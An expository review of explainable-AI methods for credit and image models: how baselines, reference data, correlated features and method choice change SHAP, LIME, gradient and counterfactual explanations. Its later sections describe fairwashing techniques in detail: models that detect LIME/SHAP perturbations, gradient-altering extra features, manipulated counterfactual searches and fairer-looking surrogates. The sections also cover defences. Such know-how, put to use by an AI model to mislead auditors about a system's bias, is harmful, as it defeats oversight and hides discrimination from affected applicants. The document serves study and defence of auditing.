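Current local explanations can teach the reader something about a model even if the developer doesn't vouch for the model's simplicity or the explanation's stability. Günther and colleagues (2025) go too far in concluding that readers cannot deduce any tangible information without such assurance. By their definition, an anchor with 99 per cent precision is uninformative for deep trees. But if the anchor is that a bank refuses 99 per cent of people with a credit score below 650, the reader learns that a random person from that group has a 99 per cent chance of refusal, whatever the model class. This doesn't count as information under their definition because the best-matching model is chosen after the sample is drawn, so the exceptions can always fall on the sampled people. SHAP scores also reveal the average output for any model class, since they sum to the output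 minus the average.

Günther and colleagues also claim that a set of uninformative explanations is always uninformative. Two anchors can refute this. Suppose one rule for refusals covers 10 per cent of applicants with a precision of 99 per cent, and a narrower rule inside it covers 1 per cent with a precision of 90 per cent. Each rule's exceptions make up 0.1 per cent of all applicants, so they must be the same people. The bank therefore refuses everyone who satisfies the wide rule but not the narrow one, so the two anchors together determine the decision for 9 per cent of applicants.

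The test also undervalues counterfactuals. It measures what a reader learns about randomly drawn people, while an applicant wants to know whether their own next application will succeed. It will succeed if the applicant reaches the suggested values exactly and the bank keeps its model. The test gives this knowledge no weight because a single input has zero probability of being drawn. In practice, few applicants will match every value exactly, so an explanation that covers a region of inputs is still useful.

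In other cases the test is too lenient. A region of any size makes a counterfactual informative, even one too small for an applicant to reach, so the cards include its size. SHAP scores with a certified region can also pass while revealing very little. If the model's output is 0.4 and the scores can vary by a total of 0.55 within the region, the explanation is informative, but the reader learns only that the model's output is at most 0.95 for everyone in the region. With 20 yes/no features, an explanation also counts as informative if it reveals the decision for just one more kind of applicant, even though about a million kinds remain unknown. Günther and colleagues leave measuring the amount of information to future work.

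Correct background knowledge can make an otherwise uninformative explanation useful. Lenders do not choose functions at random, and an applicant who knows that the bank adds up points for each feature can learn a great deal from a gradient. In the paper on explanation cards, Günther and colleagues reply that users cannot assume a model is well behaved. They trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, on American income data. Its decision boundary was so irregular that working more hours than a counterfactual suggested could undo the favourable prediction. Random forests are a standard choice for such data, so these problems can arise without an exotic model or a dishonest provider.

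In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Hullman, Guo and Ustun (2025) represent a reader's knowledge as prior probabilities rather than a fixed list of possible models. They judge an explanation by how much it could improve a decision with known payoffs. Suppose a loan is worth £2,000 to an applicant, and saving enough to reapply would take effort they value at £800. If the applicant gives the plan a 30 per cent chance of success, the expected result is a loss of £200, so it is not worth trying. If a counterfactual explanation raises that estimate to 80 per cent, the expected gain is £800.

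The counterfactual is useful to this applicant even though it is uninformative for the class of all continuous functions. But the 80 per cent depends on a guess about how often lenders' models behave sensibly near a counterfactual, and the applicant can't check that guess from the counterfactual alone. A certified region would replace the guess with a definite claim about this bank's model.

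## How do the choices behind an explanation decide what it hides?

Most applicants receive an explanation without a certified region, and its content depends partly on choices unrelated to the model. Before computing scores, the explanation provider must choose a case to compare the applicant with, a rule for handling correlated features, a method and its settings. Several options are usually defensible, and even an honest provider can choose one that leaves out the factor the applicant most needs to know about.

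### The comparison case

To explain why the bank's model f(A, B) = A × B refused the applicant with a high income and an unfavoured postcode, integrated gradients need a baseline. This could sensibly be an approved applicant or an applicant with neither feature, who corresponds to the all-black baseline used for images. A third possibility is an applicant with a low income and a favoured postcode.

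| Baseline | Income | Postcode |
|---|---|---|
| high income, favoured postcode | 0 | −1 |
| low income, favoured postcode | +1/2 | −1/2 |
| low income, unfavoured postcode | 0 | 0 |

All three rows are correct, since the scores in each add up to the applicant's output minus the baseline's. In the last row, the bank refuses both the applicant and the baseline person, so there is no difference to explain. But an applicant who sees a 0 beside "postcode" may well conclude that the postcode had no effect on the decision.

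Integrated gradients multiplies a feature's average slope by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, the difference between the feature's values in the input and the baseline. A feature with the same value in both therefore gets an attribution of 0, however much the model relies on it. With an all-black baseline, black pixels always get 0, even if a network recognises a black cat by its fur.

SHAP can miss a feature's influence in the same way. If everyone in the reference data has the applicant's postcode, fixing the postcode changes nothing, so the postcode scores 0 for any model. A branch manager might reasonably compare an applicant with the branch's other customers, who may all live in the same unfavoured postcode. The bank refuses them all, so income and postcode both score 0. If the manager instead uses high earners from the whole city, half of them in favoured postcodes, the postcode scores −1/2.

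Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, showed a similar effect on artificial data with two groups of people. They explained the output for one member of the first group twice, first with that group as reference data and then with the whole dataset. Switching the reference data moved almost all the credit from one feature to the other.

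American credit rules leave a comparable choice to lenders. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) describes two methods that the rules' official interpretation suggests for finding the principal reasons for a refusal. The lender can look for the factors on which the applicant's points fall furthest below the average of people who barely passed, or below the average of all applicants. Suppose the pass mark is 50, and an applicant gets 20 points for income and 10 for length of employment. If people who barely passed average 25 points on each, the largest shortfall is 15 points, for employment. If all applicants average 45 for income and 20 for employment, the largest shortfall is 25 points, for income. The main reason for the refusal therefore depends on which method the lender uses.

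### Features that go together

SHAP users must also decide how to handle correlated features. Suppose the bank now scores applicants by postcode alone, giving 1 to a favoured postcode and 0 to any other. The bank has ethnicity on file, but the model doesn't use it. The city is so segregated that everyone in a favoured postcode belongs to one ethnic group and everyone else belongs to another. Each group is half the population.

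SHAP's average output v(S), with the features in S fixed, has two definitions:

observational: v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]

interventional: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ]

The observational version averages over people who share the applicant's values for the features in S. The interventional version takes everyone in the reference data, overwrites the features in S with the applicant's values, and leaves their other features alone. For an applicant from a favoured postcode, the averages are:

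| Features fixed | Observational | Interventional |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| ethnicity | 1 | 1/2 |
| postcode | 1 | 1 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

The two columns differ only when ethnicity alone is fixed. Everyone of the applicant's ethnicity lives in a favoured postcode, so the observational average is 1. Overwriting the ethnicity on everyone's file changes no scores, so the interventional average stays at 1/2. SHAP averages each feature's contribution over the two orders in which the features can be fixed. Observational SHAP therefore gives ethnicity and postcode 1/4 each, while interventional SHAP gives ethnicity 0 and postcode 1/2.

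Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, used the same calculation to argue for the interventional version. They reasoned that a program's inputs cause its output, regardless of how the things they describe affect each other in the world. An input's contribution can therefore be found by changing it and leaving the others alone, which requires no theory of how ethnicity and postcode are related in the city. They thought that Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP wrongly, but that their approximation usually gave the right result. They wrote the paper partly to stop others from bringing the approximation closer to the original definition.

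Their example also shows that the observational version of SHAP can give a nonzero value to a feature the model ignores. Many users assume otherwise, because Shapley values give 0 to a player who never changes what a team earns. In the observational version, the averages v(S) take the place of earnings, and fixing ethnicity raises the average from 1/2 to 1 even though ethnicity never affects f. Only the interventional version guarantees a 0 for unused features.

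Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, replied that each version suits a different purpose. Interventional scores are true to the model because they credit only the features it uses. Observational scores spread credit over every feature that carries the same information, which makes them true to the data. Chen and colleagues left body mass index out of a linear model trained to predict deaths within five years. Observational SHAP still gave body mass index credit because it is correlated with features the model used, such as waist circumference.

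They supported each side with an experiment. For the first, they trained a model to predict loan defaults and replaced each applicant's features with average values, one at a time, in the order of their SHAP scores. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional order. It could hardly have done otherwise, because the interventional score in a linear model is

φᵢ = βᵢ × (xᵢ − μᵢ)

where βᵢ is the feature's weight and μᵢ its average. This is exactly how much the output changes when the feature is set to its average, so the experiment illustrates the definition more than it tests it.

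The second experiment used measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients. Chen and colleagues simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of the genes, and trained a linear model that tends to keep one gene from each correlated group and drop the rest. Observational scores identified more of the 40 genes than interventional scores did, because they also assigned importance to genes the model had dropped. But interventional scores did about as well when used with another linear model that spreads its weight over correlated genes. Training that model took seconds, while the observational calculation took six hours.

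In the segregated city, observational SHAP scores cannot reveal whether the bank uses ethnicity directly. If the bank replaced its model with one that uses ethnicity alone, every applicant's score would stay the same, and so would the observational SHAP scores. The interventional scores would change to 1/2 for ethnicity and 0 for postcode. But for the original model, the interventional score of 0 for ethnicity does not show that one ethnic group gets all the loans. A regulator who wants to know about that gap should compare the two groups' average model scores, which are 1 and 0, because neither version of SHAP reports the difference.

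### Problems with both versions

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) calls the choice a catch-22. To compute interventional scores, the provider has to run the model on off-distribution inputs, such as people whose ethnicity and postcode never occur together in the city. The model's outputs for such people may be accidental, or a dishonest developer may have chosen them.

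Observational scores depend on which features the provider lists. In the earlier example, f = A × B, the refused high earner has scores of +1/8 for income and −3/8 for postcode. If the provider adds ethnicity to the list as an exact copy of postcode, the observational scores become +1/12 for income and −1/6 each for postcode and ethnicity. The postcode score shrinks by more than half, and even the income score changes, although the model and the applicants are the same. Kumar and colleagues point out that two fairness audits of the same model could therefore produce different numbers.

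Observational averages are also hard to estimate. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) found them highly sensitive to sparse data. Suppose no two applicants on file have exactly the same income or age. Fixing either feature at one applicant's value then leaves only that applicant to average over, so v equals the model's output for that applicant in both cases. Income and age get identical scores, even if the model ignores age. To avoid this, the provider has to model how the features are related, which adds another set of choices.

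Other versions of the score depend on assumptions about causes in the world. Kumar and colleagues discuss a proposal by Frye and colleagues to count only the orders in which causes come before their effects. If the provider assumes that ethnicity influences where people live, ethnicity comes first and gets the entire 1/2, while the postcode, which the model does use, gets 0. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) keeps both orders but calculates how fixing one feature would affect the others in the world. If a third factor causes both features, the result equals the interventional score. A feature that the model never uses can receive 0, 1/4 or 1/2, depending on the version.

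The choice between the observational and interventional versions is still disputed. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) calls it a source of controversy and runs its fairness audit with both. Reporting both is sensible because a large difference between the results indicates that correlated features are involved.

### Eight methods as local fits

LIME openly fits a simple formula to the model around one input. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, proved that seven other attribution methods can be described in the same way. Each one finds the linear function g that minimises

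E[ loss(f, g, x₀, ξ) ]

where x₀ is the explained input and ξ is random noise that turns x₀ into neighbouring inputs. The loss measures how badly g matches the model f, either in its outputs or in its slopes.

| Method | Neighbouring inputs | What g has to match |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | extremely close to x₀ | slopes |
| SmoothGrad | x₀ plus random noise | slopes |
| C-LIME | x₀ plus random noise | outputs |
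| Integrated gradients | x₀ scaled by anything from 0 to 1 | slopes |
| Gradient × input | x₀ scaled by almost 1 | slopes |
| LIME | x₀ with random features removed | outputs |
| KernelSHAP | the same, with Shapley weights | outputs |
| Occlusion | x₀ altered one feature at a time | outputs |

A learning procedure's inductive bias is the set of assumptions it makes about its data. An explanation method also has an inductive bias, which consists of its neighbourhood, its loss and the class of simple models it chooses from. All eight methods use linear functions, for example, so none of them can express that the bank requires both a high income and a favoured postcode.

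An explanation can change with the neighbourhood it covers. Suppose a score rises by 0.01 for every £1,000 of income up to £50,000 and then stays at 0.5. For an applicant who earns £60,000, the gradient is 0. If SmoothGrad adds noise with a standard deviation of £20,000, about 31 per cent of the incomes it samples are below £50,000, so it gives an average slope of about 0.003 per £1,000. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero income attribute the whole 0.5 rise to income. Someone reading the integrated gradients might wrongly expect a pay rise to improve the applicant's score.

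Han and colleagues also proved what they call a no free lunch theorem. Let d be the smallest worst-case error that any simple model can achieve over all inputs. However well an explanation fits its own neighbourhood, its error reaches at least d in some other neighbourhood. In the example, the best straight line for incomes from £0 to £100,000 is off by 0.125 at its worst points, so every linear explanation of the score is off by at least 0.125 for some income in that range. The theorem follows almost directly from the definition of d, and the bad neighbourhood may lie far from any real applicant. Still, it means nobody can say which method is best without first specifying which inputs matter.

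Han and colleagues propose choosing a method that exactly recovers the model when the model is linear. Gradients, SmoothGrad and C-LIME do this for continuous features, while the others return each weight multiplied by the feature's value. That seems a reason to reject them only if the reader wants slopes, because the product is the feature's contribution to the output. For example, a weight of 0.01 on an income of 60 contributes 0.6.

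The choice of test matters as much as the choice of method. Han and colleagues explained a network that predicts life expectancy in different countries, then altered the features that each method had ranked least important. When they replaced those features with zero, LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, integrated gradients and gradient × input did best. When they added random noise instead, gradients and SmoothGrad did best.

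### Credit for a feature that made no difference

Even exact SHAP scores for independent features can rank an irrelevant feature above a relevant one. In *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) call a feature relevant if it occurs in at least one rule that guarantees an output (similar to an anchor with precision 1) and from which no condition can be dropped without losing that guarantee. They proved that, for any number of yes/no features, there are models for which SHAP gives this ordering.

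A lender with two features can illustrate the problem. Every applicant with a guarantor scores 0.75. Without a guarantor, applicants with a high income score 1 and those with a low income score 0. All four kinds of applicant are equally common, so the average score is 0.625. Consider an applicant who has both a guarantor and a high income:

| Order of fixing | Change due to guarantor | Change due to income |
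|---|---|---|
| Guarantor, then income | +0.125 | 0 |
| Income, then guarantor | −0.125 | +0.25 |
| Average | 0 | +0.125 |

The guarantor alone fixes this applicant's score at 0.75, so income makes no difference. Yet SHAP gives the guarantor 0 and income all the credit. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) lists this reversal as the last of four ways exact SHAP scores can mislead. A milder one, in which an irrelevant feature gets a nonzero score, occurs in the bank's original model. The unfavoured postcode guarantees the refusal by itself, but income still receives +1/8.

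One objection is that SHAP and relevance measure different things. Huang and Marques-Silva consider it in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) and answer that they cannot see what meaning the scores could have that would not mislead people who make decisions with them. But the scores do have a meaning, as averages. Having a guarantor raises the expected score of an unknown applicant by 0.125 and lowers that of a high earner by the same amount, and SHAP averages the two to zero. This correctly answers a question about averages, though probably not the applicant's question.

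This definition of relevance also hides some of a feature's influence. It counts income as irrelevant to the high earner's refusal, although the bank approves only people with a high income. *Null importance* uses a stricter causal definition, under which a feature is irrelevant only if no change to it would ever affect the outcome. By that standard, income is relevant for both lenders. Huang and Marques-Silva have therefore refuted one reading of SHAP, in which the highest score marks the feature that settled the decision. This reading is common enough for their examples to matter, although nobody knows how often trained models behave like those examples. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) also reports that the SHAP software's output showed little or no correlation with exact Shapley values in its experiments.

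### Which counterfactual to report

Counterfactual explanations avoid dividing credit between features, but the provider must decide what counts as a small change. Barocas and colleagues imagine two lenders who scale each feature by how much it varies in their own data. As a result, one lender counts $5,000 of income as equal to a year in the same job, while the other counts $10,000 as equal to a year. Suppose both use the same model, and an applicant could get the loan with either $8,000 more income or one more year in the job. The first lender treats the $8,000 as equivalent to 1.6 years, so it recommends staying in the job another year. The second treats it as 0.8 years, so it recommends earning more.

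Measuring distance by how hard each change would be in practice would make the advice more useful, but Barocas and colleagues warn that it can conceal discrimination. An applicant can't change race, so a method that looks for the easiest change will never include it, even if the decision largely depended on it. The applicant may then believe they were refused because of something within their control. Lenders also have to choose which outcome the advice should aim for. A change that secures a loan at a high interest rate may not help someone who wants a low one, and the applicant may not realise that a better rate was possible.

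For a model trained on German credit data with 20 features, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactuals for every individual. A provider could show several, as some researchers recommend, but few applicants would read a hundred. Barocas and colleagues add that outsiders could reconstruct the model from enough counterfactuals, which gives lenders a reason to show only a few.

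The advice also depends on which model the provider trained. Bordt and colleagues generated counterfactuals for a typical person in the German data using a gradient boosted tree, which adds up many small decision trees. Fewer than half of them also worked for a logistic regression, a weighted-sum model that was nearly as accurate. On breast cancer data, a linear model had many counterfactuals that changed a single feature, but a random forest with similar accuracy had none.

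Attributions vary in the same way. Bordt and colleagues trained a linear regression and a random forest on data from diabetes patients. The two models agreed on 94 per cent of predictions, but their SHAP scores could differ considerably even for a patient who got the same prediction from both. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* measured this on a larger scale and found that, among pairs of models with matching predictions, the rank correlation between their SHAP scores was below 0.5 in 35.4 per cent of cases. It gives the example of a defendant whom two models rate as high-risk, one mainly because of prior convictions and the other mainly because of age.

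### How often methods disagree

Even when the model is fixed, the choice of explanation method can change which factor appears most important. Bordt and colleagues applied four methods to one prediction by a model that estimates whether a person earns more than $50,000. SHAP gave age a large score, while DiCE, which derives its scores from counterfactuals, ranked capital gains first. LIME and interventional SHAP each produced a different pattern. They expected experts to object that the methods measure different things. They replied that this was their point, because the provider can choose among the methods.

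In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) asked 25 data scientists at American companies how often explanation methods disagree. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The data scientists cared less about the exact numbers given to features than about which features came top, in what order and with which sign. The researchers turned these concerns into six measures of agreement. Feature agreement, for example, is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common, and sign agreement also requires the signs to match.

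They then compared six methods on four datasets. For a network trained on COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for several defendants, meaning that features near the top of one list tended to be near the bottom of the other. For a classifier of news articles, most pairs placed fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same position. For images, the rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP, which both scored large patches of each picture, but 0.001 between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels.

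Some of this disagreement is only apparent. For the refused high earner, the gradient gives the postcode +1 and SHAP gives it −3/8. Both rank the postcode first, so feature agreement for k = 1 is perfect, but sign agreement is 0 because the methods make different comparisons. On the COMPAS data, gradients agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and integrated gradients agreed strongly with gradient × input, but the two pairs disagreed with each other. This is expected under Han and colleagues' framework, in which the first pair estimates slopes and the second multiplies slopes by the input.

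*Local Additive Feature Attribution* treats disagreement between explanation methods as informative only when the methods use the same baseline, handle missing features the same way and apply the same kind of perturbation. It recommends first checking that both methods explain the same output in terms of the same features. Shanklin and colleagues similarly attribute disagreement between measures of faithfulness to how people specify a general requirement for a particular use.

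Practitioners rarely check in this way. Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of explanations for COMPAS predictions to 25 researchers and engineers and asked which explanation in each pair they would rely on. In 86 per cent of the answers about resolving disagreements, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do. When explanations disagreed, participants chose KernelSHAP over the alternative 66.7 per cent of the time. The study was small, but it suggests that a method's reputation can decide which explanation people believe.

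Bordt and colleagues conclude that a complicated model's decision has no unique true reason. This is true of dividing credit between features, because there are many reasonable rules for doing so. But some other questions about a decision have a single answer, such as whether the refused high earner would have got the loan with a favoured postcode. The choice of baseline or reference data does not affect that answer.

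Other researchers try to use the disagreement or reduce it. *XALIGN* (2026) displays rules and attributions for the same model side by side, on the view that differences between explanations can reveal how the model behaves. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) makes agreement between explanations a goal of training, which changes the model itself. *GRANITE* (2026) searches for regions of inputs where different explanations agree. In the bank's model, people in favoured postcodes form such a region, because their scores depend on income alone. Every method that uses only these people as reference data will give income all the credit and the postcode 0, so the reader won't learn that the postcode matters unless the provider also discloses how the region was defined.

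## Can a model be built so that its explanations mislead?

Even an honest provider can leave out an important factor through an ordinary choice of baseline or method, but a dishonest one can shape the model, the surrogate or the data so that a standard explanation method gives a harmless-looking result. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) named this practice fairwashing and defined it as promoting the false perception that a model respects ethical values. Fairwashing is possible because most explanations depend on something other than the decisions real people receive, such as the model's output for invented applicants or its slope at one point. Whoever controls the model can often change these without changing any real decision.

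In the experiments below, researchers built the misleading models and explanations themselves. None of their papers reports a company that did so deliberately.

### Outputs for people who do not exist

LIME and SHAP run the model on artificial variations of an input, many of them unlike real data. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues plotted real COMPAS records together with LIME's variations of them, and the two sets were easy to tell apart. A model can therefore use race to decide real cases and switch to a harmless feature for artificial ones. LIME and SHAP rely heavily on the artificial cases, so they report the harmless feature.

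Take the segregated city again, where ethnicity and postcode always match, and suppose the bank approves only one ethnic group. Half of each group has a landline. The bank now alters its model so that if the ethnicity and postcode on a file do not match, the model approves anyone with a landline. No such person exists, so no decision changes. For a refused applicant without a landline, the interventional SHAP scores do change:

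| Feature | Original model | Altered model |
|---|---|---|
| Ethnicity | −1/2 | −5/24 |
| Postcode | 0 | −5/24 |
| Landline | 0 | −1/12 |

When SHAP fixes this applicant's ethnicity and fills in the rest from other people's files, half of the resulting records are mismatched, and the model's outputs for those records depend on the landline. Ethnicity's score therefore falls by more than half, and postcode now looks just as important as ethnicity.

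Slack and colleagues tested the idea on data about 6,172 COMPAS defendants, crime rates in 1,994 American communities, and 1,000 German loan applicants. Their biased models used only race, or only gender for the German data. The table gives the share of test cases in which a single harmless feature replaced the protected feature as the top-ranked feature in the explanation. The last column shows how often the model built to fool SHAP made the same decision as the biased one.

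| Dataset | LIME fooled | SHAP fooled | Same decision as biased model |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| Communities | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| German credit | 91% | 85% | 80% |

The models built to fool LIME matched the biased model's decisions every time. Those built to fool SHAP changed up to a quarter of the decisions, so they did not simply hide the original model. SHAP was also harder to fool when the disguise used two harmless features, with race dropping from first place in only about 70 per cent of cases. SHAP's local accuracy rule, which fixes the sum of its scores, tends to spread credit over several features. All these figures come from small tabular datasets, and the German test set had only 100 people.

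The disguise works only if the model can recognise artificial inputs. Slack and colleagues measured this with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is at most 1. LIME was very easy to fool once the F1 score passed 0.8. SHAP began to fail at about 0.45, but hiding race completely required very accurate recognition. Changing the size of LIME's neighbourhood or the number of SHAP's reference cases did not prevent the deception.

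One defence is to use only realistic variations. Observational SHAP averages over real people, so the bank's alteration doesn't affect it. The method gives ethnicity and postcode −1/4 each for both versions of the model. But observational scores cannot show which of two features a model uses if the features always occur together. In a less segregated city, the model's decisions on people whose ethnicity and postcode do not match would help show which one it uses.

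An auditor can check whether the model treats artificial inputs differently from real ones. If real applicants and nearly identical artificial ones repeatedly get unrelated outputs, the model may have been designed to handle them differently. But a model that wasn't designed to mislead can also behave erratically on inputs unlike its training data, so such a discrepancy is a reason to investigate, not proof of deceit.

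In *SHLIME*, Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025) reproduced the COMPAS results and then combined the two methods by multiplying each feature's LIME score by its SHAP score. The combination kept identifying race until the recogniser's F1 score reached about 0.75, and then got worse gradually. They tested it only against models built to fool LIME or SHAP separately, so it is unknown how well it would resist a model built to fool the combination. Multiplying can also hide a feature that SHAP identifies, because if race has a LIME score of 0, the product is 0 whatever its SHAP score. Showing both scores side by side would keep the SHAP score visible, which is useful because Slack and colleagues found that models built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP.

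### Slopes that change while predictions stay the same

Gradients do not need invented applicants, but they include slopes in directions in which real data never vary. Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, illustrate this with a bank that scores applicants by gender (1 for men, −1 for women) and income:

score = 0.9 × gender + 0.1 × income

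The gradient (0.9, 0.1) exposes the discrimination. The bank then adds a third feature, tax paid, which is always 0.4 × income, and uses

score = 0.9 × gender + 400.1 × income − 1000 × tax

For every real applicant, the last two terms come to 400.1 × income − 400 × income, or 0.1 × income, so no score changes. But the gradient is now (0.9, 400.1, −1000), which makes gender look negligible. The gradient still correctly describes the new formula, since an applicant's score would rise sharply if they could earn more without paying more tax. It misleads because nobody can do that. In this small example, a careful reader would be suspicious of two huge contributions that cancel.

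The same thing can happen in image networks, where it is harder to notice. Real photographs fill only a small part of the space of possible pixel patterns. Anders and colleagues describe them as lying on a d-dimensional surface in a much larger D-dimensional space. Training determines the model's outputs on the surface, and therefore its slopes along the surface, but not its slopes in the D − d directions that lead away from it. They proved that for any classifier and any chosen picture, there is another classifier that gives the same outputs everywhere on the surface but has a gradient map that closely resembles the picture. With suitably scaled maps, the mean squared difference is at most d/D. If images of 784 pixels varied in only 20 independent ways, this would be about 0.026.

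The theorem also covers the gradient multiplied by the input, and a form of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes credit for the output back through the network layer by layer. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, overstate it as a proof that no axiomatic post-hoc method can reliably distinguish fair models from unfair ones. The theorem covers only three methods, and Anders and colleagues propose more robust versions of them.

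*Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation* by Heo, Joo and Moon (2019) showed that large image networks can be manipulated to produce misleading explanations. They adjusted three networks trained on ImageNet so that GradCAM's heat maps highlighted the edge of the picture instead of the object. They measured the success rates on 10,000 test images, using a threshold for success that they chose themselves.

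| Network | Maps moved to the edge | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 89.2% | 72.4% | 71.5% |
| ResNet50 | 97.3% | 76.1% | 74.2% |
| DenseNet121 | 81.8% | 74.4% | 73.7% |

Making the maps highlight a particular wrong object was less reliable. Heo and colleagues combined photographs of elephants and fire engines and tried to swap the two objects' maps. With GradCAM, the swap worked for 76 per cent of the elephant maps and 87.5 per cent of the fire engine maps in ResNet50, but for at most 4 per cent of either in DenseNet121.

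To check whether the adjusted networks had really started to use the edge of the picture, Heo and colleagues ran a deletion test on a DenseNet121 whose maps they had altered to hide the most important pixels. Removing pixels in the order given by the original network's map had almost the same effect on the altered network as on the original. The altered map picked out important pixels less well than a random order did. This suggests that the network still relied on the same parts of the picture, although deletion tests have the weaknesses described earlier. GradCAM had passed Adebayo and colleagues' check with randomised weights, so passing that check does not protect a method from manipulation.

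Anders and colleagues altered neural networks so that their explanation maps for three datasets of small images showed the number 42. The maps scored about 0.8 for similarity to the target, where 1 is a perfect match, and the networks' accuracy changed by only about 0.2 per cent. A single altered network produced misleading maps under gradients, gradient × input and integrated gradients.

Their defence is to project the gradient onto the data surface, which removes the part that points away from the surface. Real applicants can differ in gender, or in income and the tax that goes with it. Projecting onto these two directions gives both versions of the bank's model a gradient of about (0.9, 0.09, 0.03), so gender again has the largest component. Projected maps for images were also much harder to manipulate, even when Anders and colleagues trained networks specifically for that purpose.

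Projecting a gradient requires an estimate of the surface on which the data lie. For one of the image collections, this estimate took about 48 hours on four graphics processors, and it would be harder to make for larger photographs. Like observational SHAP, projection also can't show which of two features a model uses if those features always match. For example, if ethnicity and postcode always match, a model that uses only ethnicity has the gradient (1, 0) and one that uses only postcode has (0, 1), but both gradients become (1/2, 1/2) after projection.

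### Sharp bends near the input

The person who supplies an image, as well as the model's provider, can manipulate its explanation. In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) altered images without changing the network. In one example, they changed a photograph of a dog in a way that was hard to see. The network's output stayed almost the same, but the heat map now matched the one for a photograph of a cat. They repeated this with 100 randomly selected images for each of six explanation methods, and the predicted class never changed.

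A simple function with a sharp bend shows why a model can be built to give misleading explanations. Suppose a model outputs the higher of two test results. For someone with results of 70.1 and 70.0, the gradient is (1, 0), so only the first test seems to matter. For someone with results of 70.0 and 70.1, the gradient is (0, 1), although the output is still 70.1. Networks with ReLU units have many such bends.

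Dombrowski and colleagues proved a limit for networks that replace the sharp bend of each ReLU unit with a curve:

change in the gradient's direction ≤ β × C × distance

The distance is the length of the shortest path of constant output between the two inputs. C depends on the network's weights, and β measures how sharply the units bend. A smaller β gives a stricter limit. With β = 1, the gradients for the two people with test results become about (0.52, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.52).

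Their defence is therefore to compute the explanation on a smoothed copy of the network. A β of about 1 worked well in practice and recovered the original heat maps. SmoothGrad has a similar effect but needs 10 to 50 runs of the network instead of one. It also makes the model harder to manipulate without losing accuracy. When Heo and colleagues tried to fool SmoothGrad on VGG19, top-5 accuracy (the share of images for which the right label is among the network's five best guesses) fell by around 10 percentage points. However, Mehrpanah and colleagues' measurements of SmoothGrad showed that smoothing makes explanations less faithful.

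### Searches that miss the nearest counterfactual

Many search programs start at the applicant's data and repeatedly make a small change that improves the result, so they can miss the nearest counterfactual. Suppose an applicant earning £40,000 could get a loan by earning £42,000 or by saving another £20,000. If the score dips slightly between £40,000 and £40,500 before rising, a small increase in income lowers the score, so the search recommends the savings instead. A search that starts at £40,500 recommends earning £42,000.

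Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, built networks that can hide unequal treatment from an auditor. When the auditor starts from the real data and searches for changes that would reverse the model's decision, two groups appear to need changes of similar size. But if the provider slightly alters the favoured group's data before the search, that group is told to make much smaller changes. In one example, changing a man's age by half a year was enough.

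The main test used the communities data, in which the good outcome is a prediction of low violent crime. The table compares the average size of the recommended change between communities with mostly Black residents and all others.

| Search method | Mostly Black | Other | Other, after slight alteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues' method | 35.7 | 35.3 | 1.8 |
| A version that changes fewer features | 54.2 | 52.1 | 22.6 |
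| Search guided by typical cases | 22.4 | 22.7 | 8.5 |
| DiCE | 49.6 | 42.6 | 9.6 |

For Wachter and colleagues' method, an alteration totaling only 0.8 standard deviations across 99 features made the recommended change 20 times smaller. The manipulation was less well hidden for DiCE, where an auditor would see a gap between the groups even without the alteration. On the German credit data, with seven features to change, the alteration made the advice only about twice as easy to follow. Both datasets are small. All the models were neural networks, so the results do not show whether decision trees are equally vulnerable. Slack and colleagues also assumed that the provider knows which search method the auditor will use.

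Starting the search from a randomly altered copy of the input was the most effective defence. It reduced the advantage from 20 times to 1.2 times, but the manipulated network's accuracy fell from 80.9 to 75.3 per cent. Letting the search change fewer features also helped, as did using a smaller network, though that lowered accuracy from 80 to 72 per cent. Slack and colleagues call for search methods that guarantee the nearest counterfactual, which would leave no room for this manipulation.

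### A surrogate that looks fairer than the model

A provider can also leave the model as it is and show a misleading surrogate. Suppose a bank approves 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. A surrogate that refuses 10 of the approved men and approves 10 of the refused women approves 50 per cent of each group. It disagrees with the bank about 20 of the 200 people, so its fidelity is 90 per cent.

A surrogate can hide unfairness towards a small group with less disagreement than it needs for a large one. Suppose a model judges 900 men and 100 women, and its approval rate for women is 20 percentage points lower. A surrogate that approves 20 more women, and otherwise agrees with the model, approves both groups at the same rate and has a fidelity of 98 per cent. In practice, the provider also needs a simple rule that picks out roughly the right people.

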